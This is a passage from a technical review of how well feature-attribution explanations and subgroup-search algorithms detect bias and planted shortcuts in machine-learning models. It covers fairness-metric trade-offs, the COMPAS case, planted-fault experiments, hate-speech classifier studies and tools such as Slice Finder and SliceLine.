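- Linearity: if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

SHAP has both properties, and so does integrated gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity to each feature along a path from a reference input to the actual one. The theorem also assumes that the feature can vary continuously in a neighbourhood of the person's value, and that some of the reference data lie outside this neighbourhood. Finally, it assumes that the class of models can combine any behaviour inside the neighbourhood with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it, which is true of ordinary neural networks of moderate size.

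Now suppose someone has to decide, from the attribution alone, whether the output responds to small changes in the feature. Let specificity be the worst-case probability of a correct answer when it doesn't respond, and sensitivity the same when it does. Then

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

which a coin flip also achieves.

For a model with one feature, additivity forces the attribution to equal f(x) minus the model's average output. Suppose f(x) = 0.7 and the model is flat around x. If its average output is 0.7, the attribution is 0. If its average is 0.2, because its outputs are low far from x, the attribution is 0.5. A model that rises steeply at x can also have either average. The attribution therefore depends on the model's outputs elsewhere and carries no information about its slope at x. Linearity extends the argument to many features, because a rich model class includes models that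 use only one of them.

This is a worst-case result, but SHAP and integrated gradients also performed near chance in almost all cases when Bilodeau and colleagues tested them on models trained on eight standard datasets. For images, they treated single pixels as features, which is a harsh test. Experiments with known faults are needed to determine how accurate attributions are in practice.

Some inferences are still possible despite the theorem. In a linear model, the attribution and the distance from the mean together give the weight. The gradient at x gives, by definition, the effect of very small changes. And anyone who can run the model can change the feature and see how the output changes, as researchers did with the copyright tag on the horse photos. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that enough of these direct tests will show whether the output depends on the feature, if there is a limit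 on how fast the output can change. In their example, with ten features, about 20,000 runs detect a dependence more than 90% of the time with no false alarms. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features. For a yes-or-no input such as recorded sex, which the theorem doesn't cover, the direct test takes much less computation, because it only requires flipping the input and rerunning the model.

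Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025, revised November 2026) reached a related conclusion in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other cases that the prediction alone leaves possible. By this definition, SHAP is informative for decision trees of limited depth but uninformative for trees of unlimited depth. SHAP values at x depend only on the model's average and on its outputs at points that share at least one coordinate with x, and a deep enough tree can produce any predictions on a finite set of other cases without changing its outputs at the points SHAP uses. They prove similar results for gradients and counterfactual explanations.

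The result even covers additive models like the pneumonia model, if their curves can be arbitrarily jagged. SHAP is exactly right for these models, but it gives only one point on each curve, while the doctors who read the pneumonia model could see the whole curve. The definition of "informative" is also easy to meet, so an explanation of a shallow tree may still be of little use despite the positive results.

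### Fairness measures that conflict

Even a perfect explanation of a gap leaves open which gap ought to be zero. Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) showed with a short piece of algebra that some of the choices exclude each other. Let p be the base rate, the fraction of a group that has the outcome. Let PPV (positive predictive value) be the precision, and FNR the false negative rate, which is 1 minus the sensitivity. In a group of N people, the system correctly flags N × p × (1 − FNR). Each correct flag comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the N × (1 − p) people without the outcome gives the false positive rate:

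FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a system has a precision of 0.8 and a false negative rate of 0.2 in both groups, but the base rate is 0.5 in one group and 0.2 in the other.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| With the outcome | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Without the outcome | 500 | 800 |
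| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.05 |

People without the outcome are four times as likely to be flagged if they are in group A. No adjustment can equalize all three rates unless the groups have equal base rates, the system makes no false positives, or it flags nobody who has the outcome.

The best-known case is COMPAS, a score American courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. In 2016 ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were labelled high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants who did not reoffend. The developer, Northpointe, replied that the same score meant the same risk in both groups. In the data Chouldechova used, 51% of Black and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If precision and false negative rates were equal across the two groups, those base rates alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants.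 The difference can still do harm, and the recorded base rates may reflect policing. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues that unequal false positive rates are not in themselves evidence of unfairness.

Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) generalize the conflict in *The Pokémon Theorem*. If base rates differ, no useful but imperfect score can satisfy any two of these: the same distribution of scores in both groups, the same distribution among people with the same outcome, and the same meaning for a given score. They also work out the price of a compromise. For yes-or-no decisions,

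gap in flagging rates + larger gap in error rates ≥ |p_A − p_B| × |TPR − FPR|

where TPR is the sensitivity, and the inequality holds with either group's rates on the right. With the base rates above, a system with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2 in both groups flags 50% of group A and 32% of group B. The gap of 0.18 is exactly the minimum, 0.3 × 0.6.

According to the theorem in the title, no finite checklist of criteria can certify fairness, because if the groups' data differ at all, some criterion outside the list will be violated. But a "criterion" here is the average of almost any function of the inputs, including functions that nobody would think relevant to fairness. I find the trade-off formula more useful. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) shows that the conflict between criteria need not arise when predicting a quantity, such as a cost,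 and cites evidence that several criteria can be met together if small violations are tolerated.

### What this means for automatic bias removal

An instruction to a program to "remove bias" must specify which measure to equalize and which others may get worse. Suppose the program equalizes false positive rates in the example above by lowering group A's rate to 5%. If the group's precision stays at 80%, then by the identity its false negative rate must rise from 20% to 80%. Keeping the false negative rate at 20% would require a precision of 94%, which is only possible with better predictions.

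The program can also satisfy equalized odds in a way that helps nobody, by randomly flagging 16% of the people in group B whom it had cleared and clearing 4% of those it had flagged. Group B's false positive rate then rises to 0.20, while its false negative rate stays at 0.2. Group B gets 120 more false alarms and its precision falls to 50%, while nothing changes for group A. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) warns about degraded predictions of this kind. It also notes that a group's false positive rate falls if more people who won't reoffend enter the data. Adding 1,500 such people to group A, none of them flagged, would cut its rate from 0.20 to 0.05 without preventing any false alarms.

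Separate thresholds have a different drawback. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) simulated 20,000 people in two groups, with scores that were calibrated by construction. Lowering group B's threshold to 0.30 brought its false positive rate level with group A's, at 26.9%. But someone in group B with a score just above 0.30 is then flagged, while someone in group A with the same score and the same risk is not.

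Changing the data can also mislead. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes a study in which Sariola and colleagues resampled hiring data to equalize base rates. This seemed to achieve parity on the usual measures, but a disparity of about 10% remained when they checked against data from an audit study.

A program that acted on the attributions in the credit example would probably delete postcode, since postcode accounts for the whole gap between the groups' average scores. That would make the averages equal. But if the groups repay at different rates, the new score can't be calibrated for both, because a calibrated score's average within each group equals that group's repayment rate. The program would have improved one fairness measure and worsened another, and the attributions would not have revealed this.

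## Experiments with planted faults: do explanations reveal a defect that is known to be there?

To plant a shortcut, researchers usually add a mark to the training images of one class and train a model on the altered data. They then train another model that doesn't rely on the mark. An explanation method that is useful for finding shortcuts should explain the two models differently, and someone who doesn't know about the mark should be able to notice the difference.

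### A tag, a stripe and a blur

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, ran this experiment on three tasks: estimating a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis in knee X-rays and identifying dog breeds. They planted three signals: a hospital tag reading "MGH", two vertical stripes and a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, they put the tag on the "pre-puberty" images.

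To confirm that a model relied on the tag, they took X-rays without it that the model had not classified as pre-puberty, added the tag and counted how many changed class:

spurious score = P(model predicts "pre-puberty" with the tag, given that it did not without the tag)

They called a model faulty if the score was above 0.85, and sound if it was below 0.1 for every signal and every class.

They then compared heat maps with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which measures how alike two images look. Identical images score 1. By the paper's rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. They used it in three ways:

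- Known signal: compare the faulty model's map of a tagged image with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. A high score is good.
- Cause for concern: compare the two models' maps of an untagged image. A high score is bad, because nothing in the faulty model's map would warn a user who doesn't know about the tag.
- False alarm: compare the two models' maps of a tagged image. A high score is bad, because the sound model appears to use the tag too. A variant compares the sound model's map with the ideal tag-only map.

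The scores for the hand X-rays were:

| Signal and measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tag, known signal | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag, cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag, false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Tag, false alarm (ideal map) | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Blur, known signal | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
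| Blur, cause for concern | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Blur, false alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

(The gradient map shows how strongly the output responds to each pixel. SmoothGrad averages such maps over noisy copies of the image, and guided backpropagation discards negative signals on the way back through the network.)

When the tag was in the picture, all four methods highlighted it fairly well, but none did so for the blur. The maps for the model without the fault also resembled the tag-only map, with similarity scores of 0.46 to 0.61, compared with 0.65 to 0.81 for the faulty model. A heat map that highlights a tag is therefore weak evidence that the model uses it.

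Adebayo and colleagues also tested TCAV, a concept-based method in which the user defines each concept with example images. When the user tested for the tag and the stripes, TCAV detected them with fewer false alarms than the heat maps, but it missed the blur. When the user tested only concepts a radiologist would look for, such as the wrist and the finger joints, a statistical test found no significant difference between the faulty model and the sound one. With so few concepts, this is weak evidence that no difference existed. They also tried a program that proposes concepts by cutting images into segments. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

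Ranking the training images by their influence on a prediction revealed the fault only if the user chose a test image with the planted signal, in which case tagged training images rose to the top. A common check on such rankings is whether the top images belong to the same class as the test image. The faulty models did better on this check than the sound ones, so it could have reassured a user about a faulty model.

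### The missing baseline

Adebayo and colleagues concluded from the cause-for-concern scores that heat maps don't reveal an unknown tag. But three of the four scores are between 0.35 and 0.39, which is weak similarity on the paper's scale, meaning that the two models' maps of the same untagged X-ray looked quite different.

Two sound neural networks can produce different maps if they were trained from different random starting points, so interpreting that difference requires knowing how similar the maps of two sound models are. If two sound models also score about 0.37, the difference is ordinary variation and the conclusion holds. If they score 0.8, the tag changed the maps greatly, even for images that didn't contain it. The researchers trained five models for each condition, so they could have measured this, but they report only averages over the five. Without this baseline, the three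 low scores don't support the conclusion, though guided backpropagation's 0.75 supports it better.

Even a favourable baseline would not help most users, because someone who receives a model from a supplier rarely has a fault-free version to compare it with. They have to notice that a single set of explanation maps looks wrong.

### What 200 people made of the explanations

That is closer to what Adebayo and colleagues tested next. They asked 200 people to rate dog-breed classifiers from 1 (definitely would not recommend for use) to 5 (definitely would). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Some participants heard in advance about possible spurious signals and others did not. They saw one of three kinds of explanation, or only the model's predictions. The median ratings were:

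| Explanation | Sound model, not warned | Faulty model, not warned | Sound model, warned | Faulty model, warned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SmoothGrad heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

On a scale with a midpoint of 3, no explanation led unwarned participants to reject the faulty model. Among warned participants, only the TCAV group rejected it. The paper describes these results as evidence that the methods are ineffective for unknown signals.

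The explanations did have some effect. Unwarned participants who saw any of the three rated the faulty model a point lower than those who saw none, differences the paper marks as statistically significant. Those who saw heat maps or concepts also rated it a point below the sound model. The influential training images lowered ratings of both models equally, so they only made people more cautious. A drop from "probably yes" to "not sure" might prompt a further check, but it would not stop a hospital from installing a faulty system. Medians on a five-point scale are also too coarse to show how many participants spotted the problem.

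### Letting a program read the explanations

People may fail to notice a fault because the explanation contains no trace of it, or because the trace is hard to see. To separate these possibilities, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replaced the human reader with a classifier. For each planted artifact, they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound models. They then trained a detector on labelled explanations from 70 models of each kind and tested it on explanations from the remaining 60 models. The score is the detector's accuracy, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. This design includes the baseline that Adebayo and colleagues left out, because the detector must distinguish faulty models from sound ones despite the variation within each set.

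The images were simple drawings of shapes from two collections, and the artifacts were a small square, a stripe and random noise over the whole picture.

| Explanation | dSprites: square | stripe | noise | 3dshapes: square | stripe | noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated gradients | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Influential training images | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
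| Extracted concepts | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

All the scores were better than chance. With heat maps from 3dshapes, the detector was almost always right, even about images that lacked the artifact and belonged to a class unrelated to it. With the other two kinds of explanation, its accuracy on such images was between 56% and 84%. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in the 3dshapes heat maps that would alert a person, though they did not test this with participants.

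So the explanations can contain information about a fault that isn't visible in the image, but this falls well short of a method for finding unknown faults. The detector learned from the explanations of 70 models with the same artifact, and producing those models required knowing the artifact already. It may also have learned some other consistent difference between the two sets of models. A more useful test would train the detector on explanations from models that rely on squares or stripes, then check whether it recognizes a model that relies on something else.

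Cardozo and colleagues also criticize the SSIM scores. They computed cause for concern for an invented ideal heat map, which always highlights the right place, and for a map of pure noise. The scores were 0.991 and 0.996, so the measure did not distinguish a perfect explanation from a useless one. This criticism may not apply to the hand X-rays, because Adebayo and colleagues report a similarity below 0.00023 for two images of random noise. The two teams must have computed or scaled SSIM very differently.

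### Looking for the shortcut in the training images

An untagged X-ray has no tag to highlight, so a heat map of it can at best look odd. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, look for the shortcut in the training images instead. They first score how much a training image and a test image pull the model's parameters in the same direction:

S = cos(∇L(test), ∇L(train))

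where ∇L is the gradient of the model's error on an image with respect to its parameters. A positive score means that further training on the training image should reduce the error on the test image, and a negative one that it should increase it. They then compute how sensitive S is to each pixel of the training image. The result is a heat map that shows which part of an old image affected the new prediction.

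In one demonstration, researchers put a red square in the corner of training photos of sheep and trained a model to tell sheep from cows. The model often mistook sheep without the square for cows. For one such mistake, an ordinary heat map made with the popular Grad-CAM method highlighted the sheep, which did not reveal the cause. The training photo that most influenced the mistake was of a sheep with the red square, and the new map of that photo was brightest over the square.

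To measure this, they trained models to recognize dogs, ships and cars in small images and varied the share of dog images with a coloured patch from 0% to 100%. As the share rose, the models increasingly mistook patched ships for dogs, and more of the most strongly highlighted pixels in the training images fell inside the patch. To check that the highlighted pixels matter, the researchers kept the top 20% of them in a training image, blanked out the rest of the image and trained the model on it for one step. This lowered the error on the matching test image by 0.08 on average, while keeping a random 20% of pixels raised it by 0.08.

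This is a sensible answer to the problem of the absent tag, but the evidence is limited. The sheep result is a single example, and the larger test used only five ship images for each share of patched dogs. Bacha and George added the patch to those ships themselves, so the test used a known signal. None of these experiments required anyone to find an unfamiliar shortcut from the maps.

### Bias in hate-speech detectors

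Red squares and hospital tags are easy to plant and, once you know about them, easy to see. A bias that a model picks up from ordinary data is a harder test, and it requires another way of knowing the right answer. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, got one by editing text. They studied models that classify online comments as toxic or not, took comments that mention a race, gender or religion, and replaced the words for one group with words for another. The individual unfairness of a prediction is

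IU(x) = |f(x) − average of f(x with another group's words)|

where f is the probability the model gives to the class it predicted. If a comment about Black people scores 0.80 for "toxic" and the same comment about white people scores 0.74, the unfairness is 0.06, or 6 percentage points.

They then explained each prediction with 16 variants of feature attribution and recorded the largest attribution, positive or negative, to a word naming a group. If explanations reveal bias, predictions with a large attribution to such words should also have high unfairness. The table shows how strongly the two are correlated for some of the methods, on comments about race. It also gives "comprehensiveness", a common test of whether an explanation is faithful to the model. This measures how far the prediction falls when the words with the highest attributions are hidden. BERT is an older language model that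 the researchers trained for the task, and Qwen3-4B is a small chatbot model that they only prompted.

| Method | BERT: comprehensiveness | BERT: correlation with unfairness | Qwen3-4B: comprehensiveness | Qwen3-4B: correlation with unfairness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Occlusion, absolute value | 0.79 | 0.66 | 22.48 | 0.26 |
| Occlusion | 13.16 | 0.62 | 20.05 | 0.27 |
| Attention | 4.50 | 0.62 | 10.34 | 0.14 |
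| Gradient, L2 | 4.82 | 0.50 | 12.30 | 0.32 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.77 | 0.06 | 11.41 | 0.06 |
| DecompX | 16.08 | 0.40 | – | – |
| KernelSHAP | 5.99 | 0.21 | 11.49 | 0.02 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the best methods detect biased predictions effectively. That is reasonable for BERT, although a correlation of 0.66 leaves more than half of the variation unexplained. For Qwen3-4B, the best correlation was 0.32, which explains about a tenth of the variation. A cruder test on Qwen3-4B was more encouraging. The half of its 4,000 predictions with the largest gradient attributions to race words had an average unfairness of 5.02 points, compared with 0.09 for the rest. Asking the model whether bias had influenced its answer worked much worse. The 86 predictions for which it answered yes were less unfair than the others.

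Small choices in method can change the results a lot. "L2" and "mean" both turn the same gradients into one number per word, but on BERT L2 gives 0.50 and the mean gives 0.06. Positive and negative parts can cancel in the mean but not in L2, which ignores signs.

More faithful explanation methods were not reliably better at detecting bias. DecompX was the most faithful method on BERT but came well behind occlusion at detecting bias. Across all 15 methods tested on BERT, a method's comprehensiveness, which measures faithfulness, was only weakly correlated (about 0.2) with how closely its attributions tracked unfairness. Wang and colleagues point out that faithfulness tests score the attributions to every word, while this kind of bias concerns only a few. The tests also hide words, while the measure of unfairness swaps them.

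Occlusion's success is not very surprising, because hiding a word to see how the output changes is close to replacing the word and doing the same. Anyone who has the word lists can do the replacement directly, with less computing than hiding every word in turn. An explanation is more useful when the lists are incomplete. Detection was about as good as before when the researchers looked only at attributions to five pronouns but measured unfairness with 222 words per gender.

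They also ran a small test with six annotators, who used explanations of 48 predictions to judge how much each prediction relied on racial bias. With absolute occlusion, the annotators' ratings had a correlation of 0.43 with measured unfairness. With "input times gradient" (L2 version), the correlation was only 0.12, although people found that method the easiest to interpret and its automatic score on BERT was 0.49.

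### Choosing and training a fairer model

Wang and colleagues tested whether a developer could pick the fairest of several models by choosing the one that relies least on words for groups. They used seven versions of BERT and four of Qwen3-4B, most of which they had already altered to reduce bias. They ranked the versions by their average attribution to these words on a validation set, and compared this with a ranking by unfairness on new comments. No explanation method predicted the second ranking as well as measuring unfairness on the validation set, which ranked the four Qwen3-4B versions perfectly, though a perfect ranking is more likely to occur by chance with only four versions. The researchers suggest that methods for reducing bias also change how a model's attributions behave, so comparing attributions between models can mislead even if comparisons within one model are sound.

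Explanations did better as a training signal. The researchers added a penalty for attributions to words that name a group:

L = L_task + α · L_debias

L_task is the usual training error, L_debias is the average attribution to those words, and α, chosen for both accuracy and fairness on a validation set, sets the balance between the two. With integrated gradients on BERT, the gap in the rate of missed toxic comments between comments about Black people and comments about white people fell from 8.9 to 2.1 points, while accuracy fell from 79.0% to 78.0%. Penalties based on other explanations also consistently reduced this gap.

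The integrated-gradients penalty widened the gaps in accuracy and false positive rate, from 1.6 and 1.0 points to 3.3, even when the researchers tuned α to equalize one or the other. Training BERT on extra copies of comments with the groups swapped, a method that uses no explanations, cut average individual unfairness from 3.2 to 0.5 points, compared with 1.5 for a penalty on "input times gradient". But it widened the gap in missed toxic comments from 10.0 to 18.5 points. Combining the swapped comments with the penalty reduced individual unfairness to 0.001. Wang and colleagues don't report accuracy for the combination, which matters because a model that gave every comment the same score would have an unfairness of zero.

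Penalizing an explanation during training could also make a model's bias harder to detect with that explanation. The researchers therefore repeated the detection test on the retrained BERT models. Occlusion and most of the L2 methods still detected bias about as well as before, but attention became much worse at it, especially in models trained with a penalty on attention. An auditor should therefore use a different kind of explanation from the one the developer penalized.

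### Accuracy when the right answer is known

Hiding words to test faithfulness produces broken sentences, on which a model may behave strangely. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, avoid this with artificial data in which removing a part leaves a valid input. Their images are silhouettes of birds made of separate parts, such as a beak and wings. The true importance of a part is the change in the model's output when that part is removed. They also turned the silhouettes' outlines into time series and built a table with three input features. A score of 1 means that the attributions match the true importance exactly.

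| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Table |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.522 | – |
| Gradient | 0.378 | – | 0.980 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.380 | – | 0.642 |

None of the nine methods tested was consistently accurate, and the best score for images was only 0.380. The ranking of the methods also depends on the measure. On a test of whether the maps separate important from unimportant regions, LIME scored 0.93 on the silhouettes, while the gradient scored 0.50, no better than chance.

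On the tabular data, where the gradient scored almost perfectly, the researchers define a feature's true importance as the change in output when the feature drops by one step out of a hundred. That is almost the definition of a gradient, so the gradient was bound to score best. SHAP and integrated gradients scored lower partly because they measure something different, comparing the input with a distant reference point. An auditor can use this kind of benchmark to choose a method for a given question, but not to find out whether the method would expose a biased model.

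### Explanations that are worse for some groups

All these scores are averages, so they can hide a subgroup with poor explanations, just as average accuracy can hide a subgroup with poor predictions. For example, LIME's simple stand-in might agree with the real model for most loan applicants but often disagree for a minority, who may be the people auditors are most concerned about.

*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* lists three sources of unequal explanations: how well the data represent each group, a mismatch between the explanation method and the model, and differences in how far people can act on what they learn. It proposes a formal condition for equal treatment:

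P(E(X) given X_rel = x, A = a) = P(E(X) given X_rel = x, A = b)

Here E(X) is the explanation, X_rel the features relevant to the task, and A the protected attribute. People with the same relevant features should get the same distribution of explanations, whatever their group. In the survey's example, two loan applicants differ only in their group. Both are approved, but the explanations show debt counting more heavily against one of them.

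If this condition is violated and the explanations are accurate, the model weighs debt differently for the two groups, and the explanations have revealed a bias that was not visible in the decisions. But if the explanations are inaccurate for one group, the model may be treating both applicants alike. The condition can't distinguish these cases because it compares explanations with each other and not with the model. Researchers could distinguish them by planting the same shortcut in each group's records in turn and comparing how often the explanations reveal it.

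## Searching tables of data for subgroups with high error

A developer who has the true outcomes can look for subgroups with high error without any explanation of the model, by computing the error rate of every subgroup that the recorded attributes define. There are usually too many subgroups to check by hand, so researchers have written algorithms to search them. The algorithms differ in what they count as a bad subgroup, but with any of them, some subgroups in a large search will look bad by chance.

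### Why one attribute at a time is not enough

*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which Black men, Black women, white men and white women each make up a quarter of the population. A classifier accepts all the Black men and white women and rejects everyone else. Its acceptance rate is 50% for men, women, Black people and white people, so comparing rates by race or sex alone doesn't reveal that it rejects every Black woman and every white man.

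This can happen in practice too. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* reports later experiments in which common repair methods often equalized the groups they were given but left substantial gaps between combinations of them. *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (Das, Uddin and colleagues, 2025) examines 204 GitHub repositories that use fairness software and finds that developers focus more on whole groups than on subgroups.

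The number of subgroups grows quickly as attributes are added. A rule can fix an attribute at one of its v values or leave it open, which gives v + 1 choices per attribute. The number of subgroups is the product of these choices, minus one for the rule that leaves every attribute open. For sex (2 values), race (4) and age band (5), that is 3 × 5 × 6 − 1 = 89, of which only 11 involve a single attribute. Ten attributes with five values each define 60,466,175 subgroups. In *humancompatible.detect*, Matilla, Němeček and colleagues (2025) report up to 5,772,124,799 subgroups for US Census data, using the protected attributes in California's consumer privacy law.

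Kearns and colleagues proved that auditing all these subgroups is equivalent to weak agnostic learning, the problem of finding a rule that beats guessing whenever a sufficiently good one exists. A rule that predicts a classifier's decisions better than guessing picks out a group that the classifier treats differently. In their example, "man" and "Black" each match the decision for only half of the population, but "Black man" matches it for 75%. An auditor can therefore train an ordinary model to predict the decisions from the protected attributes alone. But under standard assumptions of complexity theory, no algorithm can solve this learning problem in polynomial time on all data, even for plain combinations of yes-or-no attributes.

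This is a worst-case result, and ordinary learning methods often work on real data. Limiting the length of the rules also helps. With at most three conditions per rule, the ten attributes above define 16,175 subgroups, few enough for a computer to check every one, but this search will miss subgroups defined by longer combinations.

An auditor can't demand equal treatment for every possible set of people, because the people a system got wrong always form a set with a 100% error rate. Kearns and colleagues therefore consider only subgroups that a simple rule can describe, and multiply each gap by the subgroup's share of the population. This makes the estimates reliable, but it also makes small groups very easy to miss. In the invented hospital from the start of this report, accuracy for pacemaker patients, who are 2% of the total, is 52.5 points below the overall figure. Applying the same weighting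 to this accuracy gap gives a score of only about 0.01.

### What counts as the worst subgroup

Slice Finder, which Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, introduced, looks for large subgroups with short descriptions. It works like this:

1. Divide numeric attributes into ranges, and list every subgroup with a single condition, such as "sex = male".
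2. Compare the model's average loss (a measure of error) in each subgroup with its average loss on everyone else. Keep the subgroups whose effect size is above a threshold.
3. Starting with the largest, test whether each remaining difference is statistically significant, and report those that are.
4. Add one more condition to the subgroups that failed either check, skip any that lie inside a subgroup already reported, and repeat until there are enough findings.

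The effect size divides the difference in loss by its typical spread:

φ = √2 × (mean loss in S − mean loss elsewhere) / √(variance in S + variance elsewhere)

Chung and colleagues planted faults by choosing subgroups at random and flipping the labels of about half their members. On artificial data and census records, this search recovered the affected records more accurately than clustering similar cases or using a decision tree, which can't report overlapping subgroups. Running it on 1/128 of the 30,000 census records gave mostly the same subgroups as the full data (a relative accuracy of 0.88). These tests assumed that every subgroup was statistically significant, so they don't measure false alarms.

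Slice Finder's top result for a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 was married people (14,065 of them, with an effect size of 0.58). The model also had a higher loss for men (0.41) than for women (0.22), probably because fewer women in the data earn that much, so "no" is usually the correct prediction for them. An auditor who looked only for high error would therefore investigate how the model treats men.

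A gap in accuracy between groups doesn't necessarily indicate a violation of equalized odds, although Chung and colleagues suggest it does. A model with a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 5% in both groups satisfies equalized odds, but its accuracy is 87.5% in a group where half have the outcome and 92% in a group where a fifth do.

Xu and Vreeken (2026), in *Differential Subgroup Discovery*, come closer to searching for unequal treatment by looking for a subgroup in which two populations, such as men and women, have very different outcomes. Their method penalizes subgroups in which other attributes still affect the outcome. In one dataset, people aged 45 to 70 with a mid-level education had about the same spread of incomes as everyone else, but the men's and women's incomes within that subgroup differed significantly. A search that compared the subgroup only with the rest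 of the population would have missed this difference.

SliceLine, by Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, combines error and size in one score:

score = α × (error in S / overall error − 1) − (1 − α) × (n / |S| − 1)

Here n is the number of cases, |S| is the number in the subgroup, and α sets how much error counts relative to size. Only subgroups that score above zero qualify. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) describes a search that starts with single conditions, keeps a list of the best subgroups and adds conditions level by level. Adding a condition can only remove cases, so neither the size nor the total error of a subgroup can rise. SliceLine can therefore save time by discarding everything inside a subgroup that is too small, or that has too little total error for any part of it to reach the list, without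 missing a result. Sagadeeva and Boehm report that this pruning makes an exact search feasible even on data too large for one computer's memory.

*Looking for Trouble* (Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis, 2021) presents DivExplorer, which uses an algorithm for finding frequent combinations of items to list the subgroups above a minimum size. For each subgroup, it computes the divergence, which is the subgroup's error rate (or, for example, false positive rate) minus the overall rate. It then uses Shapley's method to divide the divergence among the conditions that define the subgroup. Each condition's share is the average change in divergence when that condition is added, taken over all the orders in which the conditions could be added.

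In the hospital example, the divergence is 52.5 points for pacemaker patients and 1.1 for patients over 65. It is also 52.5 for patients in both groups, because all the pacemaker patients are over 65. Adding "pacemaker" raises the divergence by 52.5 points if it is added first and by 51.4 if it is added second, so its share is the average, about 52. Age accounts for the remaining half point. The tool's PyPI page describes an option that removes such redundant combinations from the results, which would leave only "pacemaker".

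Matilla and colleagues use the maximum subgroup discrepancy, which compares a subgroup's shares of two collections of cases:

MSD = the largest value of |μ(S) − ν(S)| over all subgroups S

When the decisions are approvals and refusals, μ(S) is the proportion of approved people who belong to the subgroup, and ν(S) is the proportion of refused people who do. In an artificial example, approval rates were equal across races and across age bands, but the software found that young "Blue" people's share of the approved differed from their share of the refused by 11.1 percentage points. The software uses mixed-integer optimization, which guarantees that no other subgroup has a larger difference.

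These measures can rank the same subgroups differently. The table applies them to the hospital, assuming it records both the department and the pacemaker. For MSD, the two collections are the system's wrong and right predictions.

| Measure | All clinic patients (1,000) | Pacemaker patients (200) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error rate | 30% | 60% |
| Slice Finder effect size | 0.70 | 1.38 |
| SliceLine, α = 0.6 | −1.8 | −15.4 |
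| SliceLine, α = 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| SliceLine, α = 0.95 | 2.4 | 4.2 |
| MSD | 0.32 | 0.15 |

Slice Finder would report both the clinic and the pacemaker patients, with the clinic first because it is larger. MSD picks the clinic. SliceLine picks the clinic, the pacemaker patients or neither, depending on α. The clinic accounts for 300 of the 750 errors and the pacemaker patients for 120, so the clinic is a reasonable answer for someone who wants to raise overall accuracy. Someone looking for the worst-treated patients needs to find the pacemaker group, and would benefit from running SliceLine with several values of α.

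### Separating systematic error from spread

*FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) adapts a method that psychologists use to find exam questions that are unfair to some test takers. It distinguishes systematic errors from erratic ones. For example, an automatic essay grader might consistently give non-native speakers lower marks than they deserve, or it might mark some of them too high and others too low. A change to the model might correct the systematic error, while erratic marking often means that the training data included too few essays by non-native speakers.

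FairTree takes each case's error (prediction minus truth) with its sign. To test for a link with age, it sorts the cases by age and keeps a running total of how far each error is from the average:

W = (sum of (error − average error) over the cases so far) / (σ × √n)

where σ is the standard deviation of the errors. If errors have nothing to do with age, W wanders around zero. If the model undervalues everyone over 40, W climbs until 40 and then falls. A peak beyond 1.358 in either direction is significant at the 5% level. FairTree repeats the test on squared errors to detect a change in spread, after removing any systematic difference it has found. It splits the data at the strongest break, corrects for the number of attributes tested, and continues within each part.

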